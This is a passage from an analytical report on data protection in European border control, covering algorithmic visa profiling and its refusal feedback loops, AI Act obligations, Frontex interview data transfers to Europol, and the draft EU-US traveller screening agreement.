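Nationality was one of the inputs, but the Home Office disclosed little about the others. Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and law, challenged the tool together with the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity. They said that applicants of some nationalities automatically received a red rating and that past refusals influenced the ratings.

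JCWI asked the High Court in June 2020 to declare the tool unlawful. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that JCWI argued the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law. The Act treats nationality as part of race. JCWI's barristers, at Monckton Chambers (2020), added that the tool promoted confirmation bias, because the Home Office encouraged officials to rely on the rating when deciding applications.

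Before the hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool on 7 August 2020 and to redesign the process by 30 October, considering "unconscious bias and the use of nationality". It also promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection impact assessments for any new system. HuffPost UK reported that, in the meantime, staff would sort nearly all applications by facts about the individual, such as previous travel, and ignore nationality. The department told the BBC that it did not accept the campaigners' description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people".

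Monckton Chambers calls this the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. It succeeded without a court decision (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*), so no judge ruled on whether the Home Office may sort applicants by nationality. JCWI might have lost on that point, because the Equality Act lets ministers authorise some distinctions by nationality in immigration decisions.

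### Few fields and coarse groups

The critics objected to how the authorities used the data. A complaint about data minimisation would have achieved little in either country. Visa officers need to know an applicant's nationality because it determines whether the person needs a visa, and the Dutch profiles use only nine characteristics, far fewer than the visa form collects.

Using few characteristics can even make a profile less fair, as with the invented ETIAS indicator for farm workers from Norland. If a Dutch profile contained only sex, age, nationality and place of application, a 30-year-old surgeon from Paramaribo invited to a conference in Leiden would match it just as well as a man of the same age with no job and no return ticket.

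Deleting nationality from the profile would not help the surgeon much. Most people who apply in Paramaribo are presumably Surinamese, so the place of application would pick out nearly the same men. The ministry would have to remove both characteristics and check whether the remaining ones still single out the same nationalities.

The interim British method used more information about each person and less about the group. That is usually fairer, since people can be responsible for their own travel history. But it favours those who have already obtained visas. Someone from a country with a high refusal rate has had fewer chances to build a record of travelling and returning on time.

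Governments can fairly reply that overstay rates may differ between nationalities, and that EU law also uses nationality to decide who needs a visa. But the EU publishes its list of countries whose citizens need visas, and its legislature has to defend that list. A government that uses a hidden profile needs at least sound evidence that the group it flags behaves differently, and past refusals are poor evidence of that.

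### How refusals lead to more refusals

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, A and B, and 20 in each group would overstay. Some years ago, officers distrusted people from A and refused them more often, so analysts wrote a profile that now sends all applicants from A to the intensive track. At the Dutch rejection rates of March 2023, officers would refuse 330 people from A and 35 from B.

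When the analysts update the profile, they find that officers refused applicants from A more than nine times as often as those from the other group. The profile appears to be right, even though the two groups would have behaved the same way. Even if the officers refused all 20 applicants from A who would have overstayed, they also refused 310 who would have gone home on time. This mistake cannot show up in the records, because none of those people travelled.

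A previous refusal is one of the nine characteristics used in the Dutch scoring, so a refused applicant may get a closer look next time, which makes another refusal more likely. Lighthouse Reports and NRC spoke to Saadia Ourhris, a Moroccan-Dutch mother whose relative was repeatedly refused when trying to visit her. Her account doesn't establish that a profile caused the refusals, but an applicant in that position would have no easy way to find out.

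Refusals also happen for reasons unrelated to risk. According to the ministry's 2025 report, incomplete applications are often refused. If applicants in one country get worse advice about the paperwork, more of them will be refused, and an analysis that ignores the reasons for refusal will make them look more likely to overstay.

The ministry deletes or anonymises visa data after five years, but this may not remove old prejudices from the profiles. The system has been running since 2017 at the latest, so by 2023 officers had decided every application in the five-year window with advice from the algorithm. The storage limit had also removed the individual records from before the algorithm, which would have been useful for comparison.

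To its credit, the ministry uses some outcomes that do not depend on its own refusals, such as later asylum applications, though it has not published how much weight it gives them. It also compares officers' decisions with the algorithm's advice to check that officers are not following it blindly, but frequent agreement could mean either that the advice is good or that officers defer to it.

A better test would be to put a random sample of flagged applications through the normal track without telling the officers about the flag. If the refusal rate fell from 33% to 15%, more than half of the refusals on the intensive track would be due to the flag and the extra scrutiny. Some of those refusals might still be justified, because officers also find real problems when they look more closely. But the ministry would learn how much of the gap in refusal rates its own process creates, and the test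 would require no new data from applicants.

### Risk indicators for every Schengen visa

The EU has decided to build similar profiling into the Visa Information System (VIS), the shared database of Schengen visa applications. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1134* (2021) provides for risk indicators modelled on those of ETIAS. An automated mechanism will compare the VIS indicators with all short-stay visa applications, according to the summary in Parltrack's *2018/0152A(COD) Visa Information System (VIS)*.

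Under Article 9j, the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex writes these indicators too. It can combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, destination, country of first entry, purpose of travel and occupation. This list closely resembles the Dutch one but omits civil status and earlier refusals. Unlike the ETIAS list, it leaves out education. A screening board of national visa authorities, Frontex and Europol advises on the indicators. As in ETIAS, a match must not lead to an automatic refusal.

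The Parltrack summary points out that the indicators contain no personal data, and the Dutch ministry likewise says its profiles describe large groups. This is true of a rule such as "men aged 26 to 40 from a certain city", but it gives applicants little protection, because the system has to process each applicant's personal data to see who fits the rule.

The statistics behind the indicators may include abnormal refusal rates for particular groups, which could spread the feedback loop from one country to the rest. If a Dutch profile leads officers to refuse many Surinamese men, the European figures will show a high refusal rate for that group. The Central Unit might turn that rate into an indicator, and a Surinamese man who wants to visit Lisbon would then face extra checks because of how Dutch officers had treated other people.

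Pooling the data makes chance patterns less likely, because a group with 200 applications in one country may have several thousand across the Schengen area. The Central Unit could also avoid the loop by basing its immigration indicators on overstays recorded in the Entry/Exit System instead of refusals.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (2024), the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates systems according to their use. Point 7 of its Annex III lists high-risk border and migration uses, including assessing whether someone who wants to enter the EU poses a security, irregular migration or health risk, and helping officials examine visa applications. Authorities may use high-risk systems that meet the Act's requirements.

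*Migration, asylum and border control management*, a European Commission page of worked examples, describes a high-risk system that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay risk. The system uses nationality and similar proxies, and puts certain groups on intensive tracks. The example clearly resembles the Dutch system, although the Commission doesn't mention the Netherlands. An officer making the final decision would not change the classification, because under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk.

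It is less certain whether the Dutch system counts as AI at all. Rules written entirely by people generally fall outside the Act's definition. The Commission's examples include a mixed case, in which AI finds group-level indicators in historical data and a conventional program applies them to named travellers, and the Commission treats the two parts as one high-risk system. The classification of the Dutch system therefore depends on how the analysts find their profiles. If they use machine learning, the whole system is probably high-risk. If they use simple tables of past applications, it may fall outside the Act, although applicants would wait just as long. The same uncertainty applies to the ETIAS and VIS indicators.

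The high-risk category excludes AI that only analyses aggregate trends, with no identifiable people in the results, and software that only checks whether a visa file is complete.

Article 10 of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published with the latest amendments marked, sets standards for the data used to develop high-risk systems. Developers must record where the data came from and why they were originally collected. They must look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially in feedback loops, where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

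A file of past visa refusals could be complete and free of typing errors and still be a bad basis for predicting overstays. The requirement that data be representative should exclude careless use of such files, but it can also lead authorities to collect more data, since a developer with few records on some group may need more to meet it.

### Bias tests need sensitive data

An authority can detect discrimination against a group only if it knows who belongs to that group, as with race in ETIAS. The visa file contains nationality, but if the Dutch ministry deleted nationality from its analysis data for the sake of data minimisation, it could no longer count how many Surinamese applicants the remaining characteristics flagged.

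Authorities are already in that position with ethnicity. They could not use any of the nine Dutch characteristics to test Piri's complaint about families with a migration background. The GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, along with health and religion, and bans its use unless an exception applies.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally provided such an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph in July 2026 and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

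1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them, including by pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with documentation.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
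6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The 2026 regulation kept these conditions but extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. A visa authority that buys its software can therefore test it. The article allows the newly covered groups to test but does not require them to. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, so authorities can start well before the high-risk duties apply.

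The first and last conditions are a form of minimisation, and a bias test can satisfy them with little data. If a profile flags 40% of one ethnic group and 30% of another, a random sample of about 360 people from each group would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference, by a standard calculation. The Dutch ministry would need the ethnicity of several hundred applicants out of more than 700,000 a year, and it could keep the answers in a separate file that visa officers cannot open. Smaller differences or smaller groups would require larger samples.

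Getting honest answers would be harder, because applicants who suspect a visa office of ethnic profiling have good reason not to tell it their ethnicity. Guessing ethnicity from surnames would put many people in the wrong group. The fourth condition could also exclude independent researchers, because researchers would probably have to work on the ministry's behalf and under its control.

Article 4a also applies only to AI systems. If the Dutch if-then rules fall outside the Act, the ministry cannot rely on this exception and would need another legal basis for collecting data on ethnicity. The ministry might then have the most difficulty lawfully testing its simplest profiles for ethnic bias, although these are the easiest to explain to an applicant.

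### Deadlines up to 2030

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The dates now depend on the type of system and when it entered service.

| High-risk AI system | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| New system for visa or border risk assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Public authority's system already in service before that date | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
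| AI component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The last row comes from Article 111 of the EU AI Act, which covers the databases listed in Annex X, including the Schengen Information System, the VIS, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. An AI component that enters service in July 2027 has more than three years to comply, while one that enters service in January 2028 must comply immediately, which gives the agencies that build these databases a reason to hurry. ETIAS has no start date, so either rule could apply to any AI in it.

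If the Dutch profiles count as high-risk AI and their design stays much the same, the ministry has until August 2030 to meet the AI Act's requirements, about 15 years after Lighthouse Reports says the profiling began. The GDPR applies to the profiles in the meantime.

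## Frontex interviews and the personal data behind risk analysis

Frontex will write the risk indicators for ETIAS and Schengen visas, but it also analyses risk for its own operations. Frontex (2022) told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, that before it sends officers and boats to help a member state, it studies migration trends, smuggling methods, the countries people leave and the weak points in border controls. These studies are about routes, and their readers don't need to know who the individual migrants are.

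Frontex has used the same interviews for two different tasks, analysing risk and assessing individuals. When assessing a person, an officer may want to know whether a certain man steered the boat or whether a phone number belongs to a smuggler, and the answer can lead to a prison sentence. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor reprimanded Frontex for how it had passed suspects' data to Europol.

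### What a route analysis needs

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether smugglers are moving from a coast's northern beaches to its southern ones. In April, 40 boats left the north with about 20 people each. In May, 10 such boats left the north, while 30 left the south with about 40 people each. The analyst can report that most boats now leave from the south, that the southern boats carry about twice as many people, and that arrivals have risen from about 800 to 1,400. A coastguard could reposition its rescue boats using these figures alone.

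One of the people counted in the figures might be a pharmacist who crossed on 3 May with his pregnant wife and told an interviewer that he had paid a man he knew as Karim.

| Detail from the interview | Does the route analysis need it? |
|---|---|
| Date of crossing | Yes, to the nearest week |
| Places of departure and landing | Yes, as a stretch of coast |
| Number of people on board | Yes |
| Nationality | Yes, as a count |
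| Type of boat and price of the trip | Yes, if the analysis covers smuggling methods |
| Reason for leaving home | Only as a broad category, such as war |
| The pharmacist's name and date of birth | No |
| His occupation, home village and wife's pregnancy | No |
| Karim's name, phone number and Facebook account | No, though a police investigation might |

The best argument for recording names concerns the smugglers. If ten interviewees mention a Karim, he may be one man who runs the whole route or several men with a common name, and a phone number could show which. But the analyst could replace the number with a code as soon as they have compared the interviews. To understand the route, a reader of the finished study would need to know only that one organiser had filled ten boats.

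Even the useful fields can identify someone if they are too exact. If only one Nepalese man landed at a particular cove on 3 May, his nationality, the date and the place are enough to identify him. Weekly totals for a longer stretch of coast reduce that risk and still show the move south.

### How Frontex collects the information

National border authorities send Frontex reports through EUROSUR, a network for exchanging information about the EU's external borders. But Frontex collects most of its personal data through what it calls debriefing interviews, according to the EDPS's *Audit Report on the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex)* (2023). Frontex officers and interpreters, under a team leader from the host country, question people the authorities have intercepted crossing the border without permission. They ask about the journey, the reasons for leaving and the smugglers'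 methods. Frontex deployed more than 800 debriefing officers in 2024, according to Solomon's *Frontex unlawfully shared thousands of people’s personal data with Europol* (2025), an investigation with Le Monde, El País and Netzpolitik.

The officers may not interview children, and they must stop an interview if the person asks for asylum or shows clear signs of trauma. They leave the interviewee's name and date of birth out of the report. An intelligence officer from the host country validates the report, and Frontex stores it in a database of reports from its joint operations.

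Each report then had two uses. Analysts in the Risk Analysis Unit used a redacted version for studies of operations and of countries outside the EU, which also inform policymakers. A second team worked on a programme called Processing of Personal Data for Risk Analysis (PeDRA). Despite that title, the team passed the most sensitive data to Europol, the EU's police agency. This was what the interviewee had said about suspects, including names, phone numbers and Facebook IDs. Frontex's redaction is good evidence that route analysis does not need the suspects' names.

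Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, told the European Parliament that the programme had both aims from the start (*Exchange of personal data between Frontex and Europol*, 2022). In October 2016 Frontex notified his office that PeDRA would also cover terrorism and would send data back to the member state that had supplied them.

Frontex's *Management Board Decision 69/2021* (2021) set out a further expansion. In its summary of the draft, Frontex (2021) listed associates, victims and witnesses of cross-border crime alongside suspects. The EDPS criticised the new rules in June 2022, and Frontex suspended the work.

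### The audit of October 2022

EDPS staff visited Frontex's headquarters in Warsaw on 5 and 6 October 2022. Their report, dated 24 May 2023, contains 36 findings and 32 recommendations, 24 of which Frontex had to carry out by set deadlines.

Frontex regarded the interview reports as anonymous because they did not name the interviewee. The EDPS found that some contained enough detail to identify the person anyway; for example, there was probably only one pharmacist with a pregnant wife on the boat of 3 May. Other reports did not identify anyone on their own, but Frontex had access to further information that could reveal the interviewee, so these reports were pseudonymised rather than anonymous. Data protection law therefore applied to material that Frontex had treated as outside it. After the audit, Frontex still described the interviews as "voluntary and anonymous", according to WTOP's *EU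 data authority launches probe into Frontex migrant interview breaches* (2023).

Frontex also cited anonymity to explain why it kept no record of people's consent to be interviewed, telling the European Ombudsman that such a record would reveal who they were. This is a poor use of data minimisation, because without a record nobody can show that an interview was voluntary. The Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) ensures* respect for migrants' rights in these interviews concluded that Frontex could record consent and still keep the reports confidential. One way would be to keep a signed consent form in a separate file.

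A signature would not show whether the interviewee chose freely. The EDPS pointed out that the authorities are holding interviewees or restricting their movement at the time, and that interviewees may incriminate themselves. For example, a man who mentions that he steered the boat for an hour may have described an offence. Frontex replied to the Ombudsman that nobody faces adverse legal consequences for agreeing to an interview, and that it has no duty to provide a lawyer because interviewees face no criminal charge. But Solomon reports that, in March 2025, Frontex's own Fundamental Rights Office warned of cases in which interviews had led to criminal investigations of the interviewees.

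The EDPS also doubted that the interview data were adequate, relevant and necessary for risk analysis, as Article 4(1)(c) of Regulation 2018/1725 requires. This minimisation rule constrains the interviews more than it constrains the ETIAS form, because Frontex and the host state, rather than the legislature, decide what the interviews are for and how to conduct them. They must therefore justify the details they record.

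Frontex had trouble doing so. The EDPS considered the information unreliable and found it unclear how analysts used it, how useful it was, and which other sources went into the same studies. The EDPS did not find a breach on this point but issued recommendations.

Unreliable testimony matters more for some uses than for others. If a few interviewees in a thousand misremember the beach, the trend will hardly change. But errors that many people share do not cancel out. If frightened interviewees tend to blame smugglers of one nationality, the analysis will exaggerate that group's role. The EDPS worried that Frontex's studies might lead to unfair targeting of certain groups. Even a single false name can do harm when officers use the testimony to identify a suspect.

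People named by interviewees could not easily find out that they had been named. Frontex had no technical means of searching its interview reports for a particular person, so it struggled to answer anyone who asked what data it held about them. It also sent sensitive information by unencrypted email.

### What "strictly necessary" demanded

Article 90(2)(a) of the Frontex Regulation allows Frontex to send Europol a suspect's data only if Europol strictly needs them to perform its mandate. Here the test applies to each transfer rather than to a whole system. Before sending Karim's number, Frontex would have had to establish that Europol needed it for one of its lawful tasks.

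The audit adds that Frontex may collect suspects' data only to meet needs that Europol, Eurojust (the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors) or national authorities have identified. It may not stockpile names in case one turns out to be useful.

In practice Frontex sent the reports automatically, as Wiewiórowski told the Parliament's civil liberties committee on 8 November 2022, based on what his staff had seen in Warsaw. Solomon reported that Uku Särekanno, Frontex's deputy director, assured the committee that month that each transfer followed "a case-by-case assessment". Frontex later said that Särekanno had spoken in good faith, based on how the agency understood its practice at the time.

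The audit found that Frontex appeared to have broken Article 90(2)(a), its own management board's rules, and Article 71(1)(c) of Regulation 2018/1725, the minimisation rule for data used to fight crime. The EDPS then opened an investigation. On 8 January 2025 the EDPS (2025) announced that Frontex had infringed Article 90(2)(a) and called this "a severe breach". It limited the sanction to a reprimand because Frontex had stopped the transfers five days after the audit report. Since then Frontex had sent suspects' data to Europol only once, after what the EDPS described as an individual, precise and specific assessment.

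The announcement does not say how many people were affected. Solomon obtained the EDPS's final report through a freedom of information request and found that Frontex had sent Europol 4,397 interview reports between 2020 and 2022. From these, Europol processed the data of 937 suspects and produced 875 intelligence reports for national police. That is about one suspect for every five interview reports, which suggests that many interview reports contained little that Europol could use. The ratio does not measure how many, because several interviewees may have named the same person.

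From 2016 to 2023, Frontex passed on the data of more than 13,000 people, according to figures Solomon obtained from the agency. Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol shadow IT* dates the transfers to 2019–2023 and describes the people as interviewees. Solomon's version is more plausible, since Särekanno had already given the committee a figure of about 13,000 in 2022 and called them "possible suspects".

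### From a mention to a police file

The pharmacist mentions Karim while explaining how he crossed the sea. Solomon reports that the EDPS found Frontex routinely labelled anyone mentioned in an interview as a suspect, including people the interviewee only "has heard of". Once the report is in a police database, an investigator in another country can search for Karim's name and read that an EU agency has linked him to smuggling. The investigator may not know that the claim came from a frightened man repeating what another passenger had told him. Europol's copy remains even if Frontex later deletes its report.

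Helena Maleno, who alerts the authorities to migrants in distress at sea, found reports of Frontex interviews in her police file. In 2015 and 2016 Frontex officers had interviewed migrants who reached Spain by boat, and three of their reports linked her to smuggling networks and included her Facebook account. Solomon reports that Spanish police obtained the three reports from a Europol database in late 2016. A Spanish prosecutor dismissed the case in April 2017 after finding nothing criminal, but the police passed the file to Morocco, where a judge questioned her about the Frontex reports. The court acquitted her in 2019.

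The Frontex reports show that what migrants say in an interview can reach a court in another country. Statements that migrants made after landing in Spain came up in a courtroom in Tangier, even though a prosecutor had already dropped the Spanish case. The reports may not have started the Spanish investigation, and they predate the transfers that the EDPS examined.

### What Frontex changed

Frontex now shares personal data with Europol only in response to "specific and justified" requests. By May 2025 Europol had made 18, and Frontex's data protection officer had approved four. Frontex has also let its fundamental rights monitors observe interviews since February 2023. It has adopted new interview procedures, but they are not binding. A Frontex spokesperson told Solomon that the agency had "drawn clear lessons".

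Investigators will miss some leads under the new system, because Europol can ask about a number that has come up in one of its cases but will not learn of a smuggler whom only Frontex's interviewees have mentioned. Both agencies say the interview data help to expose smuggling networks and support prosecutions. That may well be true, but if the chance of an unexpected match were enough to justify a transfer, every transfer would be strictly necessary and the assessment of necessity would be pointless.

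It is less clear what will happen to the data already transferred. Frontex formally told Europol on 21 January 2025 that the transfers had been unlawful. According to Wiewiórowski, Europol must therefore identify the data concerned and erase them or restrict their use. A Europol spokesperson said the reprimand did not mean Europol's own processing had broken the rules, but did not say whether Europol would delete any data. Computer Weekly reports that members of the European Parliament were still pressing the Commission about the transfers in June 2026.

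Frontex's Consultative Forum, which advises the agency on fundamental rights, wants stricter oversight of the interviews but considers them essential for intelligence on smuggling, according to World Border Congress' *Frontex Consultative Forum publishes its 13th annual report*.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Frontex regulation, which the Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate. The Commission's *Commission proposes a stronger Frontex* (2026) presents the agency as the EU's central actor for protecting borders and organising returns. According to Salzano's *The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation* (2026), the agency's standing corps would grow to 17,500 staff by 2034.

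The changes to data processing are also large, on the reading of the Protect Not Surveil coalition, which campaigns against the plan. Its article, EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), lists several:

- The regulation would give the debriefing interviews an explicit place in law.
- Europol could routinely consult personal data that Frontex has collected.
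- EUROSUR could include personal data in exceptional cases, such as facial images and details of someone's physical and mental state.
- A new centre would monitor social media for trends in migration and feed aggregated results into risk analysis.

Routine access for Europol would matter most, because Frontex must now assess each transfer, and if Europol can look up the data itself, there may be no transfer to assess. The legislature could keep this protection by requiring Europol to justify each search, or by letting it see only data that Frontex has already checked. Without such a safeguard, the new law could legalise much of what the EDPS reprimanded.

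Social media monitoring would produce aggregate figures, which is the right form for route analysis, but the centre would first have to collect posts by individuals, many of whom will never travel to Europe. The coalition notes that the EDPS stopped similar monitoring by the EU's asylum agency in 2019.

Two other proposals affect the same data. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) reports that one would give Europol unprecedented access to personal data connected with current and potential cross-border investigations. The other, a June 2026 proposal available from the Council of the EU, would give the EDPS clear powers to supervise Frontex's crime-related data, modelled on those it has held over Europol since 2022. According to the proposal, Frontex's founding law does not regulate this supervision.

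## The proposed EU and US exchange of traveller screening data

Under a planned agreement, US border officers could query the national databases of EU member states about people who want to travel to the United States. The EDPS oversees Frontex and Europol when they exchange data about suspects, but it does not oversee US border officers.

In February 2022 the US government announced that every country in its Visa Waiver Program would have to enter into an Enhanced Border Security Partnership with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The programme lets citizens of 43 countries visit the US for up to 90 days without a visa, according to *Forced border partnership* (2026), an article critical of the plan. The Council of the EU says in a note that the partnership would give DHS access to national biometric records for immigration screening, and that the US expects it to be working by 31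 December 2026.

The US made a similar demand in 2009, as Lund and Berthélémy note in a July 2026 analysis for the campaign group EDRi. The agreements that followed cover fingerprints and DNA, but only in criminal investigations, whereas the new partnership would cover travellers who are not under investigation.

The European Commission negotiates a framework agreement with the US that sets common rules but does not by itself authorise any data transfer. Each member state then makes its own agreement with the US, naming the databases and the types of information covered.

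### From a travel application to a European database

Statewatch published a leaked draft on 1 May 2026, together with its criticism, *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws*. The draft, *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026), is a Council document of 16 April. If a Portuguese engineer applied to visit Boston, it would work like this:

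1. US officers may send Portugal a query if they have "reason to believe" that her visit could pose a genuine risk to public security or public order. She must also have a link with Portugal, such as citizenship or an earlier stay.
2. The query contains her identity details, her fingerprints, or both.
3. A Portuguese computer answers in near real time. If it finds a match, it confirms this and sends her name, date of birth and photograph, where it has them.
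4. Portugal assesses whether the match points to a risk, such as a conviction or an immigration violation. If its bilateral agreement provides for this, it sends the US "indications of risk".
5. US officers may ask for more. A Portuguese official must check that the request meets the agreed conditions before sending anything.

The exchange is reciprocal, so Portugal could send the same kind of query about an American tourist.

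Article 3 covers US nationals, EU citizens and citizens of other countries. A Moroccan who once applied to live in Portugal and now wants a US visa could therefore be the subject of a query, although she does not benefit from visa-free travel for Portuguese citizens.

Some of the triggers in Article 7 are specific to the traveller, such as doubts about a passport. Others are much wider, including risk scenarios based on "trend analysis of suspicious activity" and the existence of information about the traveller in US systems. Read literally, the last of these would cover anyone who has visited the US before. It could also lead to repeated queries. Lund and Berthélémy expect DHS to store the European replies in its Automated Targeting System, which profiles all travellers to the US using watchlists, airline bookings, commercial data and social media. A reply about the engineer in 2027 would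 then be a reason to query her again in 2029.

Article 7(9) limits replies to information that is "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is needed". This is almost the GDPR's wording, but the limit applies to the reply and not to the decision to send a query. Article 12 requires only that processing in general be relevant and not "excessive or overbroad".

The draft sets no maximum storage period. Under Article 19, each side sets its own and reviews it periodically. According to Lund and Berthélémy, DHS keeps biometric and biographic records for up to 75 years. The PNR Directive limits storage to five years, even for passengers who have aroused suspicion.

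The rules on onward use are also broad. Article 12 treats any criminal investigation as a compatible purpose, along with administrative proceedings linked to the facts of the application or border check. US authorities would need Portugal's consent to pass the engineer's data to a third country, but not to another US authority.

### The EDPS's conditions

On 17 September 2025, before negotiations began, the EDPS (2025) issued Opinion 24/2025 on the plan. Its summary, *Sharing of personal data with the United States must be accompanied by* (2025), calls the agreement an important precedent because the EU has never before agreed to large-scale sharing of personal data for another country's border control. The table compares the EDPS's main conditions with the April draft.

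| EDPS's condition | April 2026 draft | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Define narrowly whose data the countries share | Travellers of any nationality with a link to the country, if a broad trigger applies | Barely |
| Define narrowly which data they share | Short list for the query and first reply; bilateral agreements decide the rest | Partly |
| Exclude all direct or indirect sharing from the EU's large databases | National systems only, but no express ban on data copied from EU systems | Partly |
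| Justify each query clearly and specifically | "Reason to believe"; logs of each query's purpose are optional | No |
| Inform travellers | A general published notice is enough | Partly |
| Allow redress in US courts regardless of citizenship | Whatever remedies each side's law provides | No |

The failure to require a justification for each query matters most for data minimisation. Article 7(5) requires a query to include a reference number and the kind of encounter, such as a visa application, but not the reason for suspicion. Portugal therefore could not tell whether a query was prompted by a forged passport or by a statistical profile. A short reason code would fix this without revealing much more about the traveller.

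The redress condition would probably require new US rules. Lund and Berthélémy explain that the US Privacy Act gives rights to US citizens and residents, and that a 2015 law extends some of them to EU citizens only for data transferred to fight crime. The 2015 law does not cover data transferred for border screening.

### One query or a whole database

EU police forces already use a less intrusive system, Prüm, to compare fingerprints and DNA with each other. Its first automatic reply is only "hit" or "no hit". The country that holds the record then has time to examine a request for the person's details, and may refuse it. Under the April draft, the first reply includes personal details, so Lund and Berthélémy conclude that a member state would share more with the US than with another member state.

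At the other extreme, a country could open its database to routine searches on everyone who travels. Biometric Update's *EU extends data deals with UK, starts negotiating with US* reports that the US may not get direct access to national databases. But many individual queries can reveal much of the same information as direct access. If US officers queried every Portuguese traveller, they could learn even from one-word answers which of those travellers the Portuguese police had on file.

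The choice of database matters as much as the number of queries. In an invented example, a million citizens of one country travel to the US in a year. US officers find reason to query 2% of them, and 3% of the travellers, whether queried or not, are in their country's database of convictions.

| Whom the US queries | Matches in the convictions file | Matches in the civil register |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged travellers only | 600 | 20,000 |
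| All travellers | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

A civil register lists every citizen, so every correct query about a citizen produces a match. The first step would filter out nobody, and each match could lead to a photograph and a risk assessment. According to Lund and Berthélémy, a DHS privacy assessment indicates interest in civil registers as well as police records and immigration status. A country that wanted to minimise data would keep the register closed and open only a short list of serious convictions and alerts.

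Sending a photograph with the match could help an officer in Boston clear the engineer in minutes if she shares her name and birthday with a convicted smuggler. But good fingerprints would usually show whether she is the smuggler without a photograph. For a query by name, the photograph could wait until an official in Lisbon had looked at the file, at least when the traveller is still at home.

A query that returns "no hit" can also do harm, because Portugal learns from it that the engineer wants to travel and that US officers have doubts about her. The draft has no specific rule on deleting queries that find nothing. Cryptographic methods can hide a query from the authority that answers it, but they do not limit how many queries the US sends.

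Article 1(5) requires the bilateral agreements to set a maximum number of people to be screened, taking account of technical capacity, real travel volumes, current risks and reciprocity. The list does not include necessity, and the article does not prevent a maximum as high as the number of travellers. A joint committee will receive figures on queries and matches, which would at least show whether searches had become routine. The listed figures do not include how many matches concerned people who posed a real risk, so the committee could not calculate an error rate from them.

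### The case for a common framework

The alternative to a common framework may be a set of separate deals. The draft's preamble notes that the US already has partnerships with certain member states, and Lund and Berthélémy point out that the existing agreements are not public. Under Article 4, the US would commit to aligning those partnerships with the framework. A small country negotiating alone would be less likely to obtain that commitment. Even the EDPS supported an EU framework, according to Euractiv's *EU countries gear up to let US tap their citizens’ biometrics*.

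The Commission also wants to preserve visa-free travel. *EU–US* (Cuomo, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the agreement contains "robust data protection safeguards" in line with EU law and the Charter. Losing visa-free travel would also reduce travellers' privacy, because US visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts and make them public. Applicants for visa-free authorisation may still leave the social media question blank, although the US announced plans in December 2025 to make it compulsory.

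These are good reasons to have a framework, but they do not show that this one is strong enough. Article 5 allows bilateral agreements to add kinds of exchange the framework doesn't cover. Governments also had doubts. Statewatch's *US searching for “security threats” in European data* quotes Lithuania calling "public security and public order" ambiguous and Belgium asking for a clear explanation of the risk. France disputed that the EU had exclusive power to negotiate.

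### Which criticisms the text supports

The title of *Forced border partnership* refers to US authorities querying political views and ethnic origin. Under the draft, a query contains only identity details and fingerprints, so US authorities cannot search by political views or ethnic origin. But Article 20 permits processing such data under "appropriate safeguards", and the measures it lists are optional. A police file sent at the last step could therefore reveal a person's political views.

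US negotiators opposed a ban on transferring sensitive data, arguing that other information might reveal it indirectly, according to Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026). Other information can reveal sensitive data, as the Detroit example in the ETIAS guidance shows, but that does not justify allowing an authority to send a field that records someone's religion or political party.

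Lund and Berthélémy also object that Article 7 omits political opinion from its list of grounds for discrimination, and conclude that opposition to the US government would become a "permitted" reason for a query. That conclusion goes too far, because the words "in particular" mean the list only gives examples. The omission is still worrying, since the article forbids only discrimination that is arbitrary and unjustifiable.

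The concerns about automation are better founded. Article 21 allows fully automated decisions with serious consequences if domestic law authorises them and the traveller can obtain human intervention, but a traveller who does not know that a computer made the decision is unlikely to ask for it. The demand for near real-time indications of risk also leaves Portuguese border officials little time to check them.

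The claim that member states could not refuse a transfer on data protection grounds is only partly right. Article 4(3) deems transfers to comply with the rules on sending data abroad once the safeguards are in place. Article 11 still allows refusals under a bilateral agreement, for instance where a reply would conflict with domestic law, though automatic replies leave little opportunity to refuse.

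The most convincing criticism is that the April draft allows data to be used for too many purposes. The CJEU has held that fighting ordinary crime cannot justify the mass screening of airline passengers, and in Opinion 1/15 it rejected vague rules on further use. The draft covers any "genuine risk" to public order and allows reuse in any criminal investigation. The Court could distinguish the draft from mass screening because it requires a reason for each query, but that distinction weakens as the range of acceptable reasons grows.

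### Negotiations at the end of 2026

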